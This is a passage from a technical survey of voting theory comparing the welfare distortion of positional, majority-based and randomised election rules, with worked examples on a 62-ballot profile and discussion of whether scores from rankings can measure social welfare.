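Together, the ceilings and floors limit how bad a choice can be. If d wins, no rival can be worth more than 35.2, and d is worth at least 4.25, so d's distortion is at most 8.3. The exact figure is 5.7, because the utilities that put c at its ceiling do not put d at its floor.

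### The harmonic lottery

Boutilier and colleagues used the ceiling to prove a guarantee on the distortion of the harmonic lottery. Half the time, this lottery picks a candidate with equal chances for all, and the other half it picks one with chances proportional to harmonic scores. A lottery's distortion compares the best candidate's welfare with the average welfare of the candidate it picks.

The proof has two cases, depending on whether the harmonic score of the candidate who is best for the voters is above or below n√((ln m + 1)/m).

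The harmonic scores of all candidates add up to n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which is at most n(ln m + 1). If the best candidate's score is above the threshold, its share of this total, and therefore its chance of winning the second kind of draw, is at least 1/√(m(ln m + 1)). The lottery uses this draw half the time, so it elects the best candidate with a probability of at least 1/(2√(m(ln m + 1))), and its expected welfare is at least that fraction of the maximum.

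If the score is below the threshold, the best candidate's welfare is too, because welfare can't exceed the score. In that case, choosing a candidate uniformly at random does well enough. The candidates' welfares sum to n, so a random candidate has welfare n/m on average. The rule chooses this way half the time, so its expected welfare is at least n/(2m). Dividing the threshold by n/(2m) gives 2√(m(ln m + 1)), the same bound as before.

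The distortion is therefore at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)), which is of order √(m log m). With 100 candidates, this is about 47, whereas ignoring the ballots and picking a winner uniformly at random has a distortion of exactly m, or 100. But the proven limit is lower than m only when there are at least 15 candidates, so it isn't useful for most elections for public office, which have fewer.

Ebadian and colleagues give a method for computing the exact distortion of such lotteries for up to five candidates. The exact figures are much lower than the general limits, and the lottery with the lowest exact distortion is sometimes not the one with the lowest limit.

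On the 62 ballots, the harmonic lottery has a distortion of about 2.3, compared with 5.7 for electing d outright. But a lottery that gives every candidate an equal chance has a distortion of only 2.4. With so few candidates, nearly all of the protection comes from drawing lots rather than from the harmonic scores.

### Electing the top harmonic scorer

The guarantee applies only to the lottery, not to a positional rule that always elects the candidate with the highest harmonic score. In the four-voter example, x has a harmonic score of 2 and each of the others has about 1.78, so x wins even though its social welfare may be zero. The harmonic score ratio is 1 for x, the best possible, and 1.12 for a, but x's distortion is infinite while a's is 8.9.

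The same thing can happen with any larger number of candidates, because a second place then scores more than the average place on a ballot. A candidate whom everyone ranks second can therefore beat rivals who share the other places equally. With three or four candidates, a second place scores less than the average, so the winner must have some first places and the distortion is finite. Even then, no part of the proof for the lottery applies to the winner.

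A candidate's ceiling puts an upper limit on how much voters could lose by rejecting that candidate, but it doesn't show how much they would gain from the candidate's election. The lottery gives candidates with high ceilings a greater chance because voters could lose a lot by rejecting them, but it still gives every other candidate some chance. A rule that always elects the candidate with the highest ceiling treats that candidate's maximum possible value as a likely one.

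### The best possible guarantees

Boutilier and colleagues also proved that no lottery can have a distortion of lower order than √m. In the proof, the voters are split into √m equal groups, each with its own favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of these favourites a chance of 1/√m or less. If that candidate's group values only that candidate and all other voters are indifferent, the candidate is worth at least n/√m and every other candidate is worth at most n/m, yet the lottery rarely elects the better one.

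*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* introduced the first lottery to reach this order, the Stable Lottery Rule. It starts with a random committee of √m candidates, drawn so that for any candidate, fewer than n/√m voters on average prefer that candidate to every committee member. Half the time, the rule elects a random committee member, and otherwise it elects a random candidate from the whole field.

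To see why this works, compare the committee with the best candidate, y. A voter either prefers y to every committee member or likes some member at least as much as y. The members' combined worth therefore falls short of y's by at most one unit for each voter who prefers y to all of them. On average, there are fewer than n/√m such voters, and the draw from all candidates makes up for the shortfall.

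The table compares the guarantees for 100 candidates.

| Method | Order of distortion | Proven limit for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, maximin or Copeland | unbounded | none |
| Plurality | m² | 10,000 |
| Equal-chance draw | m | 100 |
| Harmonic lottery | √(m log m) | 47 |
| Stable Lottery Rule | √m | 20 |

One advantage of the harmonic lottery over the Stable Lottery Rule is that voters can never raise their expected utility by misreporting their rankings. No other lottery with this property has a distortion of lower order.

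Another simple lottery elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter. Its distortion is of order m√m (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023, *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*), so for large m it does worse in the worst case than a draw that ignores the ballots. Armstrong and Mattei found that this lottery was the best of its kind on average. Judging by the average instead of the worst case therefore reverses the assessment of lotteries, as it does for single-winner rules.

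Lotteries do better because they hedge. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* gives an example with three voters, who rank p, q, r; q, p, r; and p, r, q. Candidate p wins under every common rule but has a distortion of 2.5, since the two voters who rank p first may be indifferent while the voter who ranks q first cares only about q. Electing p with probability 59% and q with probability 41% cuts the distortion to about 1.54. But this lower figure is an average over draws, and a group that votes once gets a single winner, which would be q about two times in five.

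### Other ways of scaling utility

The ceiling of 1/k depends on unit-sum scaling. Suppose instead that every voter's favourite is worth 1 and other candidates can be worth anything from 0 to 1. A voter's tenth choice can then be worth as much as their favourite, so the harmonic score is no longer an upper bound on welfare. The harmonic lottery's distortion rises to order m^(2/3) log^(1/3) m. The Stable Lottery Rule keeps its distortion bound of 2√m, because the proof requires only that no candidate is worth more than 1 to a voter and that each voter's utilities add up to at least 1.

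If utilities aren't scaled, every lottery has a distortion of at least order m, because we can't tell from the ballots which voter, if any, cares enough to outweigh all the others. Choosing an alternative uniformly at random is as good as any rule, up to a constant factor, so rankings are almost useless for protecting welfare. Any better guarantee requires an assumption about how voters' utilities compare.

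### Between the average and the worst case

Some researchers keep the worst case over ballots but average over utilities. In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) assume that all utilities are independent draws from one distribution between 0 and 1, but that the designer of the rule doesn't know which distribution. They propose a positional rule, binomial voting. With m candidates, the points for place k are proportional to the chance of getting at least k heads in m tosses of a fair coin. Four candidates would get 15, 11, 5 and 1 points.

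The coin toss represents whether a draw is above the median utility, which has an even chance of happening. The points therefore measure the probability that the candidate in place k gives the voter at least the median utility. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that, for any ballots, the winner's expected welfare is at least half the median utility multiplied by the best possible expected welfare. If the median is 0.5, the best candidate's expected welfare is at most four times the winner's.

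We can derive the figure by dividing the points by 2^m, which turns them into probabilities. These average one half over the places on a ballot, so the winner scores at least n/2. Each unit of score corresponds to an expected utility of at least the median, and no candidate's welfare can exceed n. Binomial points, unlike harmonic points, put a lower bound on expected welfare, so they can support a guarantee for a single winner.

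With four candidates, binomial voting gives points close to Borda's. Rescaled so that first place gets 1 and last place gets 0, its points are 1, 0.71, 0.29 and 0. On the 62 ballots, it elects d with 690 points, against 410 for a.

The guarantee weakens as the median falls, and no rule can avoid this kind of weakness altogether. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that for any fraction of the best expected welfare, however small, there are ballots and two distributions for which no candidate reaches that fraction under both. Borda does stay close to the best expected welfare for every distribution near enough to uniform. Gonczarowski and colleagues regard their assumption that utilities are independent as the main limitation of their work, since real voters tend to like candidates of the same party.

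*Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) also averages over the ballots, with every ranking equally likely. For some distributions, every rule still has a distortion of order m. In the paper's example, each utility is 1 with a probability of 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise, so on average only one voter likes one candidate. Everyone else ranks the candidates at random, so no rule can reliably find the candidate that voter likes. But when utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a random choice has an average distortion of at most 2.

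The example also shows a weakness of ratios, which can be very large even when the loss is very small. The distortion grows with m, yet the whole electorate has only about one unit of utility at stake.

### When ballots are noisy

The worst case for Borda requires voters who get no utility from x to always rank x second. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) instead assumes that voters' rankings are partly random. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a voter picks each candidate as first choice with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the voter's utility for that candidate. The voter then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. A higher β makes the rankings less random.

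In this model, a voter who strongly prefers one candidate to another nearly always ranks them in that order, but a voter who barely cares ranks them almost at random. If the voters in the earlier example cared only about their favourites, they would rank x at random among the remaining candidates, and in a large electorate x would lose to every rival.

Alipour and Goyal proved that with many voters, Borda and Copeland both have a distortion of at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), regardless of the number of candidates, m. This bound is about 2.2 when β is 1 and about 5.1 when β is 5. Plurality's distortion grows at least as fast as the smaller of e^β and m, so Borda and Copeland again have lower distortion than plurality when β and m are both large.

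Caragiannis and Procaccia earlier studied software agents that turn their utilities into votes in whatever way works best. Each agent's utilities sum to one. If each agent votes for a single candidate, with probability equal to its utility for that candidate, a candidate's expected number of votes equals its welfare. Random votes can therefore convey how strongly agents prefer candidates, which a strict ranking leaves out.

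These results replace one assumption about voters with another. The limit for Borda and Copeland rises with β, and the old problem returns as the noise disappears. The noise must also make indifferent voters' ballots look different from those of voters who care. It won't do so if indifferent voters follow a party's recommended order or rank a familiar name second out of habit.

### How much the worst case should count

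The most common complaint about distortion is that it describes elections that rarely happen. Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model the "least practical" of the three they study. Borda's losses were small in their test on joke ratings, which supports the complaint. Alipour and Goyal think that results such as plurality's advantage over Borda have limited distortion's influence on the design of real voting systems.

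The rarity of worst cases does not fully settle whether weights should guard against them. The worst cases arise when the voters who rank a candidate low care much more than those who rank the candidate high. The average-case theorems exclude this by assumption, but it is plausible whenever a proposal deeply affects a minority. An organiser who suspects this pattern has good reason to check the result's distortion.

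It is less clear that an organiser should choose a rule by its distortion. On the 62 ballots, an organiser who minimised distortion would prefer an equal-chance draw to electing d, even though d beats every rival by majority and has the highest expected welfare under each of the distributions considered earlier. That choice makes sense only for people who would accept a probable loss of welfare to avoid a large but unlikely one. Gonczarowski and colleagues add that a public official doesn't need a guarantee for every possible set of utilities, because the ballots become public after an election but the utilities never do.

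### Unit-sum scaling as a welfare judgement

The second major objection is to the scaling of voters' utilities. In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz collects the usual reasons for scaling. It gives each voter an equal say and makes the result independent of the units in which voters measure their utility. It also makes reasonable guarantees possible, a reason Aziz describes as somewhat "self-serving".

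Equal say is a principle of fairness, and it can conflict with measuring how much good a candidate does. Suppose one voter would be delighted with any of three candidates and another with only one. Unit-sum scaling counts the first voter's delight as a third of a unit for each candidate and the second voter's as a whole unit. A candidate's measured welfare also depends on who else is running. If a near-copy of candidate a joins the race, a's supporters must split their unit between the two, and a's measured welfare halves even though nobody's opinion of a has changed.

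Gkatzelis and colleagues accept scaling as part of the goal. They allow voters to have utilities of any size, and aim to maximise the sum after dividing each voter's utilities by that voter's total. The harmonic score is an upper bound on this scaled sum. Someone who thinks strong feelings should count for more has no reason to treat it as an upper bound on welfare.

Aziz suggests a way to interpret the guarantees without comparing utilities between people. If a choice has a distortion of at most 5, no alternative can make every voter more than five times as well off, however each voter's utilities are scaled. This is true but very weak for a single winner. A voter whose favourite wins cannot do better under any alternative, so if a candidate with at least one first place wins, no alternative can make every voter better off at all. On the 62 ballots, those candidates include b, the Condorcet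 loser.

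## The view that maximin and Copeland scores measure majority support

Borda and harmonic scores are each linked to utility, while maximin and Copeland scores count majority support. A ratio of two maximin scores or two Copeland scores therefore compares support rather than welfare. But a rule can elect good winners even if its score doesn't measure how good they are, and the Copeland rule is the clearest example.

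### What the two scores count

Candidate d's maximin score of 37 in the opening example means that, for each rival, at least 37 of the 62 voters prefer d to that rival. The score also shows how large a majority it would take to replace a candidate. If candidate a held office and the group required 43 votes to replace an incumbent, a would stay, because at most 42 voters prefer any one rival to a.

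The Copeland score ignores such margins, so d's win over b by 52 to 10 counts the same as its win over c by 37 to 25.

Both scores also measure how far a candidate is from being a Condorcet winner. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance Rationalization of Social Rules*, study a general framework of this kind. It starts from profiles in which the winner is beyond dispute and elects the candidate who needs the smallest change to the actual profile to become such a winner. If a Condorcet winner counts as beyond dispute, two measures of change lead to the two rules:

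- Under Copeland, the change is the number of pairwise results that would have to be different. This is m−1 minus the candidate's score, with a tie counting as half a change.
- Under maximin, the change is the number of ballots that would have to join the profile. A candidate with score s who isn't yet a Condorcet winner needs n − 2s + 1 new ballots with that candidate in first place.

| Candidate | Pairwise results to change | Ballots to add |
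|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 23 |
| b | 3 | 43 |
| c | 1 | 13 |
| d | 0 | 0 |

Borda fits the same framework but sets a stricter standard for an undisputed winner, whom every voter must rank first. A candidate's distance from this standard is the number of swaps between neighbours needed to bring the candidate to the top of every ballot, which is 55 for d and 109 for a. Every voter who doesn't already rank the candidate first adds to this distance, whereas only the majorities matter under maximin and Copeland.

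The framework helps show what the scores mean, but it can't justify any of these rules by itself, because almost every known rule fits it if the measure of change is chosen freely. Hadjibeyli and Wilson give some quite artificial measures as examples.

### Opinions that change without changing the scores

Suppose five voters rank five candidates:

- One voter ranks x first, then w, p, q, r.
- Two voters rank w first, then x, p, q, r.
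- Two voters rank w first, then p, q, r, x.

Candidate x beats p, q and r by 3 to 2 and loses to w by 4 to 1, so x has a Copeland score of 3 and a maximin score of 1. Now suppose the last two voters move x from last place to second. Candidate x then beats p, q and r by 5 to 0 but still loses to w by 4 to 1. Its Copeland and maximin scores stay the same, while its Borda score rises from 10 to 16.

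If the voters' utilities fall in equal steps, the change reduces the ratio of w's welfare to x's from 1.9 to 1.19. The maximin score ratio of x stays at 4, and its Copeland ratio stays at 1.33.

Copeland scores can also change a great deal when welfare hardly changes. In an election with 101 voters and eleven candidates, a candidate x who is first on 51 ballots and last on the other 50 beats all ten rivals by one vote. If one voter moves x from first place to last, x loses to all ten, and the Copeland score drops from 10 to 0. The maximin score drops only from 51 to 50.

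These examples, and the fact that maximin scores do not add up across groups of voters, are strong reasons to deny that either score measures welfare, but not to reject the scores as measures of majority support. Someone who thinks each voter should have equal weight in each contest, however much that voter cares, will find no fault in the scores. But that person should read a maximin ratio of 4 as four times as many supporters in the hardest contest, and a Copeland ratio of 3 as three times as many victories.

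### Judging the winner instead of the score

Squaring every Copeland score would leave the winner unchanged but change the ratio between d's and a's scores from 3 to 9. A guarantee about the winner's welfare would still hold, since it depends only on who wins, so it is not evidence that the score measures welfare.

The main guarantee for Copeland comes from a model in which voters and candidates are points in a space. The space may be physical, as when a town decides where to build a library, or its dimensions may be political issues. Voters rank candidates from nearest to farthest, and the distance between a voter and a candidate measures how bad that candidate is for the voter. The model assumes only that distances are the same in both directions and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

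The metric distortion of a rule is the chosen candidate's total distance from the voters divided by the smallest such total for any candidate, in the worst case over all profiles and all distances that fit them. It needs no unit-sum scaling. Because it compares distances instead of utilities, a metric distortion of 5 isn't comparable with a 5 for the earlier kind of distortion.

No rule that always names a single winner can have a metric distortion below 3. Anshelevich and colleagues illustrate this with two candidates, a and b, each preferred by half of the n voters. Suppose the rule elects a. The voters who prefer a could be midway between the candidates, half a unit from each, while the voters who prefer b are at b's location, one unit from a. The voters' total distance is then 3n/4 to a and n/4 to b.

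### Why a majority limits the loss

If at least half the voters prefer w to x, then w's total cost is at most three times x's.

Let D be the distance between w and x. A voter who prefers w is at least as close to w as to x, and the voter's distances to the two add up to at least D, so the voter is at least D/2 from x. If a share q of the n voters prefer w, the total distance from all voters to x is at least qnD/2.

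Voters who prefer w are no farther from w than from x. Each of the others is at most D farther from w than from x, by the triangle inequality. The total distance to w therefore exceeds the total distance to x by at most (1−q)nD, which is at most 2(1−q)/q times the total distance to x. This makes the total distance to w at most 2/q − 1 times the total distance to x, a bound that *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (2019) uses to study several rules. For a bare majority, q is 1/2 and the bound is 3.

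A Condorcet winner's cost is therefore at most three times the minimum. A larger majority gives a tighter limit, which can be calculated from the maximin score. If a candidate has score s, at least s of the n voters prefer that candidate to any given rival, so the candidate's cost is at most 2n/s − 1 times the minimum. On the 62 ballots, this limit is 2.4 for d, 4.0 for c, 5.2 for a and 11.4 for b.

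So within this model, a maximin score limits the welfare loss but doesn't measure the amount of welfare. The maximin ratio between d and a is 1.85, but the pairwise limits allow a's cost to be anywhere from about half of d's to 5.2 times d's.

Candidate x, whom everyone ranked second in the earlier four-voter example, does far better under this model than under unit-sum scaling. Three of the four voters prefer x to any given rival, so x's total distance from the voters is at most 1.67 times that of the best candidate. Electing a instead would favor the voter who ranks a first, who may be right beside a, but the other three voters are at least as far from a as from x.

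### Copeland's limit of 5

When there is no Condorcet winner, the Copeland winner w may lose to the best candidate, x. In that case, w beats or ties with some third candidate, y, who beats or ties with x. If there were no such y, x would beat w and every candidate whom w beats or ties with, so x would have a higher Copeland score than w.

*Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) gives a lemma that if a share α of voters prefer w to y, and the same share prefer y to x, then w's total distance from the voters is at most 2/α + 1 times x's. With α equal to 1/2, this limit is 5. Applying the limit of 3 twice gives a limit of 9, which can't be reached because the two steps require different voter positions. For w's total distance to be three times y's, half the voters must be exactly where y is. For y's total distance to be three times x's, every voter must be either at x or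 midway between x and y.

An example with 101 voters comes close to that limit:

- 50 voters rank x first, then w, y.
- 50 voters rank y first, then x, w.
- One voter ranks w first, then y, x.

Candidates w, x and y lie on a line in that order, with one unit between neighbours. The first 50 voters are at x, and the next 50 are midway between x and y. The last voter is one unit from each candidate, which is impossible on the line but satisfies the triangle inequality. Voters may rank equally near candidates in any order. The total distance from the voters is 26 for x, 76 for y and 126 for w.

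Candidate w beats y by 51 to 50, y beats x by 51 to 50, and x beats w by 100 to 1. All three have a Copeland score of 1, so electing w on a tie-break would give a perfect score ratio, even though w's social cost would be 4.8 times the lowest. With more voters in the same proportions, that multiple approaches 5. The maximin scores would have shown w to be the weakest candidate, with 1 for w and 50 for each of the others.

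As *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) points out, a rule based only on who beats whom can't distinguish between the three candidates in a cycle. If such a rule always names a single winner, its metric distortion is at least 5, and no such rule has a lower distortion than Copeland. Ramon Llull described the Copeland rule in the thirteenth century. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), no single-winner rule that predates the study of metric distortion has a lower distortion than Copeland.

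### The figure for maximin

Since maximin takes account of the size of majorities, it might seem safer than Copeland. In the worst case it is much less safe.

A maximin winner always has a score of at least n/m. Suppose every candidate scored less than that. Each would then have a rival whom more than (m−1)/m of the voters prefer. Moving from any candidate to that rival, then to the rival's own rival, and so on, must eventually form a loop, because there are only m candidates. Fewer than n/m voters disagree with each step in the loop, and there are at most m steps, so fewer than n voters disagree with at least one step. Some voter must then agree with every step, which is impossible because that voter's ranking would be circular.

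By the limit of 2/q − 1, with q equal to 1/m, maximin's metric distortion is at most 2m−1. It can come close to that. Take three voters and four candidates:

- One voter ranks w first, then x, y, z.
- One voter ranks y first, then z, x, w.
- One voter ranks z first, then x, y, w.

Every candidate has a maximin score of 1, so a tie-break may elect w, and in a larger electorate a few more supporters of w would let it win without one. But x, y and z could all be at the same point as the second and third voters, with w one unit away and the first voter midway between. The voters' total distance is then 2.5 to w and 0.5 to each of the others, a ratio of 5. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) uses the same pattern with m candidates for a different model. Here it gives a ratio of 2m−3, so maximin's metric distortion is between 2m−3 and 2m−1.

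| Rule | Metric distortion | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m−1 | 19 |
| Borda | 2m−1 | 19 |
| Maximin | between 2m−3 and 2m−1 | 17 to 19 |
| Copeland | 5 | 5 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | 3 |

Maximin's bad cases occur only in profiles without a Condorcet winner. The winner's social cost can exceed three times the minimum only if its maximin score is less than n/2, so an organiser can check after counting the ballots whether that limit is guaranteed for a particular election. Copeland scores don't allow this check because they leave out the size of each majority.

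### Better rules, and noisier voters

Single-winner rules that use the full table of pairwise counts can achieve lower distortion than Copeland. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* conjectured that they couldn't, but Munagala and Wang found a rule with a distortion of 4.236 in 2019. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) lowered this to 3.932 and proved that no such rule can go below 3.112. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) narrowed the gap between these bounds.

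Rules that use the full rankings can achieve a distortion of 3, the lowest possible for choosing a single winner without a lottery. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) proved this with a fairly complicated rule, and Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler one, Plurality Veto. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns removing a point from their least favorite remaining candidate, and the last candidate with points wins. Rules that use a lottery can achieve lower distortion, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* reports one with a distortion of 2.5.

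This ranking of the rules depends on voters always ranking the nearer candidate higher. *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) studies large electorates in which voters only tend to do so, with a parameter θ that is higher when there is less noise. Copeland's distortion remains constant as the number of candidates, m, grows, and its limit is lower than without noise. Plurality Veto loses its guarantee, and its distortion grows at least as fast as m^(1/(1+θ)). Borda's grows like m^(1−2/θ) when θ is above 2 and doesn't grow when θ is lower. The assumption of perfectly consistent voters therefore explains much of Borda's poor figure in the table, but not Copeland's good one.

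### When distances are the wrong model

These proofs rely mainly on the triangle inequality, the condition that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It implies that replacing x with w can't harm any voter by more than the distance between the two candidates. If a minority cares a hundred times as much as the majority about the choice between w and x, the majority must therefore be nearly indifferent. Even then, the majority must be a good distance from both candidates, so the total distance from voters to the better candidate can't be close to zero.

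Gkatzelis and colleagues give reasons the condition might fail. People choosing a site for a facility may care whether it is on their way to work, and voters may trust one politician more than another with the same views. Harm may also grow faster than distance. In the two-candidate example, if harm is the square of the distance, the ratio is 5 instead of 3.

It is often hard to know in advance whether the condition holds, so Gkatzelis and colleagues looked for rules with low distortion whether or not it does. Existing rules can have high distortion in one case or the other. Under unit-sum utilities, Copeland's distortion is unbounded and Plurality Veto's is at least of order n/m, so it grows with the number of voters. The harmonic lottery's metric distortion is unbounded because it gives every candidate some chance of winning, even one who is extremely far from every voter.

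A modified rule, Pruned Plurality Veto, provably has constant metric distortion and unit-sum distortion of order m², both the best possible orders for a rule that picks a single winner. The Truncated Harmonic Rule also achieves the best possible orders for lotteries, up to a logarithmic factor. A designer who worries about both models therefore doesn't have to choose between them, at least in terms of growth rates.

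### Voters who also care about others

Flanigan and colleagues instead assumed that voters give some weight to the common good, and they put no limit on utilities, not even a common scale. When a voter with public spirit γ ranks the candidates, the voter's own utility has weight 1−γ and the average utility of the electorate has weight γ.

Their opening example has 100 voters. Half get a utility of 1 from a and 0 from b, and the other half get 0 from a and 100 from b. If everyone votes selfishly, a and b tie, and electing a gives up 99% of the possible welfare. But with a public spirit of only 2%, each of a's supporters values a at 0.99 and b at 1, so all 100 voters rank b first.

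The argument resembles the one for distances. If a voter ranks w above x despite x's higher average utility, the voter must get enough personal utility from w to make up the difference. This gives w a minimum welfare, which grows with the number of voters who rank w above x. If a share q of the voters rank w above x and everyone's public spirit is at least γ, x's welfare is at most (z/q + 1) times w's, where z = (1−γ)/γ.

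The same two-step argument then gives Copeland a limit of (2z+1)². This limit applies to every rule that elects from the uncovered set, which contains the candidates who beat every rival directly or through one other candidate, with ties counted as wins. Plurality, Borda and maximin have a limit of mz+1, and the worst cases for Borda and maximin reach at least (m−1)z+1. Veto has no limit.

No positional rule can match Copeland when there are many candidates. Flanigan and colleagues proved that, with m candidates, every positional rule has a distortion of at least order √m in this model. If first place gets 1 point and last place gets 0, one of the first √m steps down the ballot must be worth at most 1/√m of a point. Suppose most voters rank the best candidate just above that step and another candidate, w, just below it. Then a fraction of voters of order 1/√m can make w win by ranking w first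 and the best candidate last. Because so few voters rank w above the best candidate, w may have very little welfare. The lowest distortion Flanigan and colleagues achieved with a positional rule was of order m^(2/3).

The comparison is less favourable to Copeland when there are few candidates. Copeland's limit is lower than plurality's only if m is greater than 4/γ, which means more than eight candidates when public spirit is one half and more than 40 when it is one tenth. Copeland's limit is constant in the number of candidates, but it can still be high. At a public spirit of one tenth, it is 361, while plurality's limit with ten candidates is 91, both for the worst case.

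The model also requires voters to know roughly how much each candidate would benefit everyone else. Flanigan and colleagues proved that the limits rise gradually as voters' estimates get worse, and that Copeland keeps a constant limit even if almost half the voters are entirely selfish. They suggest public deliberation to increase both knowledge and public spirit.

### When the Condorcet winner has the most welfare

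The guarantees so far limit how bad the winner can be. *Condorcet meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2015) shows that, under stronger assumptions about the distribution of utilities, a Condorcet winner exists and maximises total utility. Pivato's earlier working paper explains the reasoning in terms of averages and medians.

Candidate a has higher social welfare than candidate b if voters' utility for a minus their utility for b is positive on average. A majority prefers a to b if the median of these differences is positive. If the average and the median have the same sign for every pair of candidates, the candidate with the highest welfare also beats every rival in a pairwise majority vote.

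The median and average gain can have opposite signs when strong feelings are mostly on one side. If 60 voters gain 1 unit each from having a instead of b, and 40 lose 2 each, the median gain is 1 but the average is −0.2. The utilities that made a the best candidate on the 62 ballots followed this pattern, since 20 voters cared only about a and 42 barely preferred d.

A large enough gap in welfare rules out such a conflict. The average and median of voters' utility differences between two candidates are never more than one standard deviation apart, so if the average difference is larger than one standard deviation, a majority must prefer the candidate with more welfare. Pivato also described random processes in which the average and median nearly always have the same sign when the electorate is large. In one, voters' utilities come from a joint normal distribution in which every candidate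 has a different average. In another, voters' positions are spread symmetrically in all directions around a centre, a voter's utility falls ever more steeply with distance from a candidate, and no two candidates are equally far from the centre. The candidate nearest the centre then beats every rival and has the most welfare.

Maximin and Copeland would both elect the Condorcet winner in these electorates and so maximise welfare. This is consistent with the theorem of Boutilier and colleagues that a positional rule has the highest expected welfare, because the theorem assumes that the candidates have the same prospects. Here the candidates must differ on average, and the electorate must be large enough for the differences to show. Pivato accepts that there is no general link between electing Condorcet winners and welfare, and that only data can show which distributions real voters have.

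Pivato also suggested that Copeland scores might estimate each candidate's rank in welfare, as well as identify the winner. The estimates should be good if the average and median disagree for only a few pairs, and if these disagreements are independent of each other and become rarer as the welfare gap widens. He left this as a question for future research. Even if it is true, the scores would estimate only ranks, so a Copeland ratio can't show whether the candidates in first, second and third place are almost equally good or far apart.

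### The mean voter's favourite

If politics has a single dimension and voters like candidates less the further they are from their own position, the median voter's favourite beats every rival. With more dimensions, there may be no Condorcet winner. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found that no rival can beat the favourite of the mean voter, whose position is the average of all voters' positions, if victory requires 64% of the vote.

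The figure is a rounded form of 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, so the mean voter's favourite keeps at least 36.8% support against any rival. In the simplest version, voters prefer the nearer of two candidates, and the density of voters is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over a region without dents or holes meet this condition, but the distribution of an electorate split into two distant camps does not.

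The proof uses the fact that, in such distributions, any straight cut through the space leaves at least 1/e of the voters on the side that contains the mean. If the cut is halfway between the mean voter's favourite and a rival, the mean voter is on the favourite's side by definition. Everyone on that side votes for the favourite, so the favourite gets at least 1/e of the votes against any rival.

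Maximin has a much better guarantee under Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions. The mean voter's favourite then has a maximin score of at least n/e, so the maximin winner does too. With q = 1/e, the limit of 2/q − 1 means that the winner's total distance from the voters is at most 2e − 1, or about 4.4, times the minimum. That is slightly better than Copeland's general guarantee, and it doesn't grow with the number of candidates. The profiles on which maximin does as badly as plurality need voters spread in a way that these conditions exclude.

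The maximin score is also directly linked to welfare if harm is the square of distance. A candidate's total harm is then n times the squared distance from the candidate to the mean position, plus an amount that is the same for every candidate. The mean voter's favourite therefore has the most welfare, and its maximin score is at least 36.8% of the electorate.

A low maximin score can therefore show that a candidate isn't the best one, provided all these assumptions hold. If the 62 voters were a sample from such an electorate, the cut-off would be about 23 votes. Candidate b, with 10, is well below it. Candidate a, with 20, is also below it, but by too little to draw a conclusion from a sample this small. Candidates c and d, with 25 and 37, both pass, and the test can't show which of them is better or by how much.

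## The view that no score computed from rankings measures welfare

Every guarantee so far depends on the assumption that voters have a utility or a distance for each candidate, and that these can meaningfully be added across voters. Many economists have rejected that assumption. Others accept it but deny that rankings contain enough information to estimate the total. On either view, points are a way to choose a winner, and d's Borda score of 131 on the 62 ballots does not measure welfare.

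### What a ranking leaves out

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins helped persuade his profession that comparisons of utility between people have no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", he wrote, in a passage that Amartya Sen quotes in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999). According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Kenneth Arrow also held, in his 1951 book, that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". He built his theory of social choice on rankings alone.

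*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) gives a further, practical reason to rely on rankings. If someone claims to prefer x to y, we can offer both and see which one they take. No similar test shows how much they prefer it. Choices between lotteries come closest, but they reveal attitudes to risk, which may differ from strength of preference.

Sen instead objects that rankings leave out comparisons of gains and losses between people, which he thinks matter. He argues that economists lost these comparisons when they gave up measured utility, and were left with much the same information that Borda and Condorcet had used to count votes.

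The loss matters in the 62-ballot example because candidate a would overtake d in welfare if a's 20 supporters cared enough more than the other voters. The ballots would stay the same, so the scores would too.

In 1970 Sen proposed a broader framework, the social welfare functional, which starts from everyone's utilities instead of their rankings and returns a social ranking. It makes explicit which comparisons a welfare judgement needs. As d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) explain in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, adding utilities requires a common unit, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss. Judging by the worst-off person requires comparing how well off people are. Arrow later allowed for judgements such as that it is better to be me in one situation than you in another. These are enough to identify the worst-off person, but not to determine whose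 gain is larger.

If Robbins was right, there is no total welfare to compare, so distortion is as meaningless as treating the score ratio as a measure of welfare. If Sen is right, the welfare comparison behind distortion makes sense, but it can't be made from a score ratio without further assumptions about voters.

### What d'Aspremont and Gevers say about Borda

Ayadi and colleagues write that the Borda count is often seen as a measure of social welfare, and they cite the handbook chapter by d'Aspremont and Gevers. The chapter includes Borda as an example of a social welfare functional because Borda turns individual utilities into a social ranking. But d'Aspremont and Gevers end their discussion of Borda by rejecting it as a method for judging welfare.

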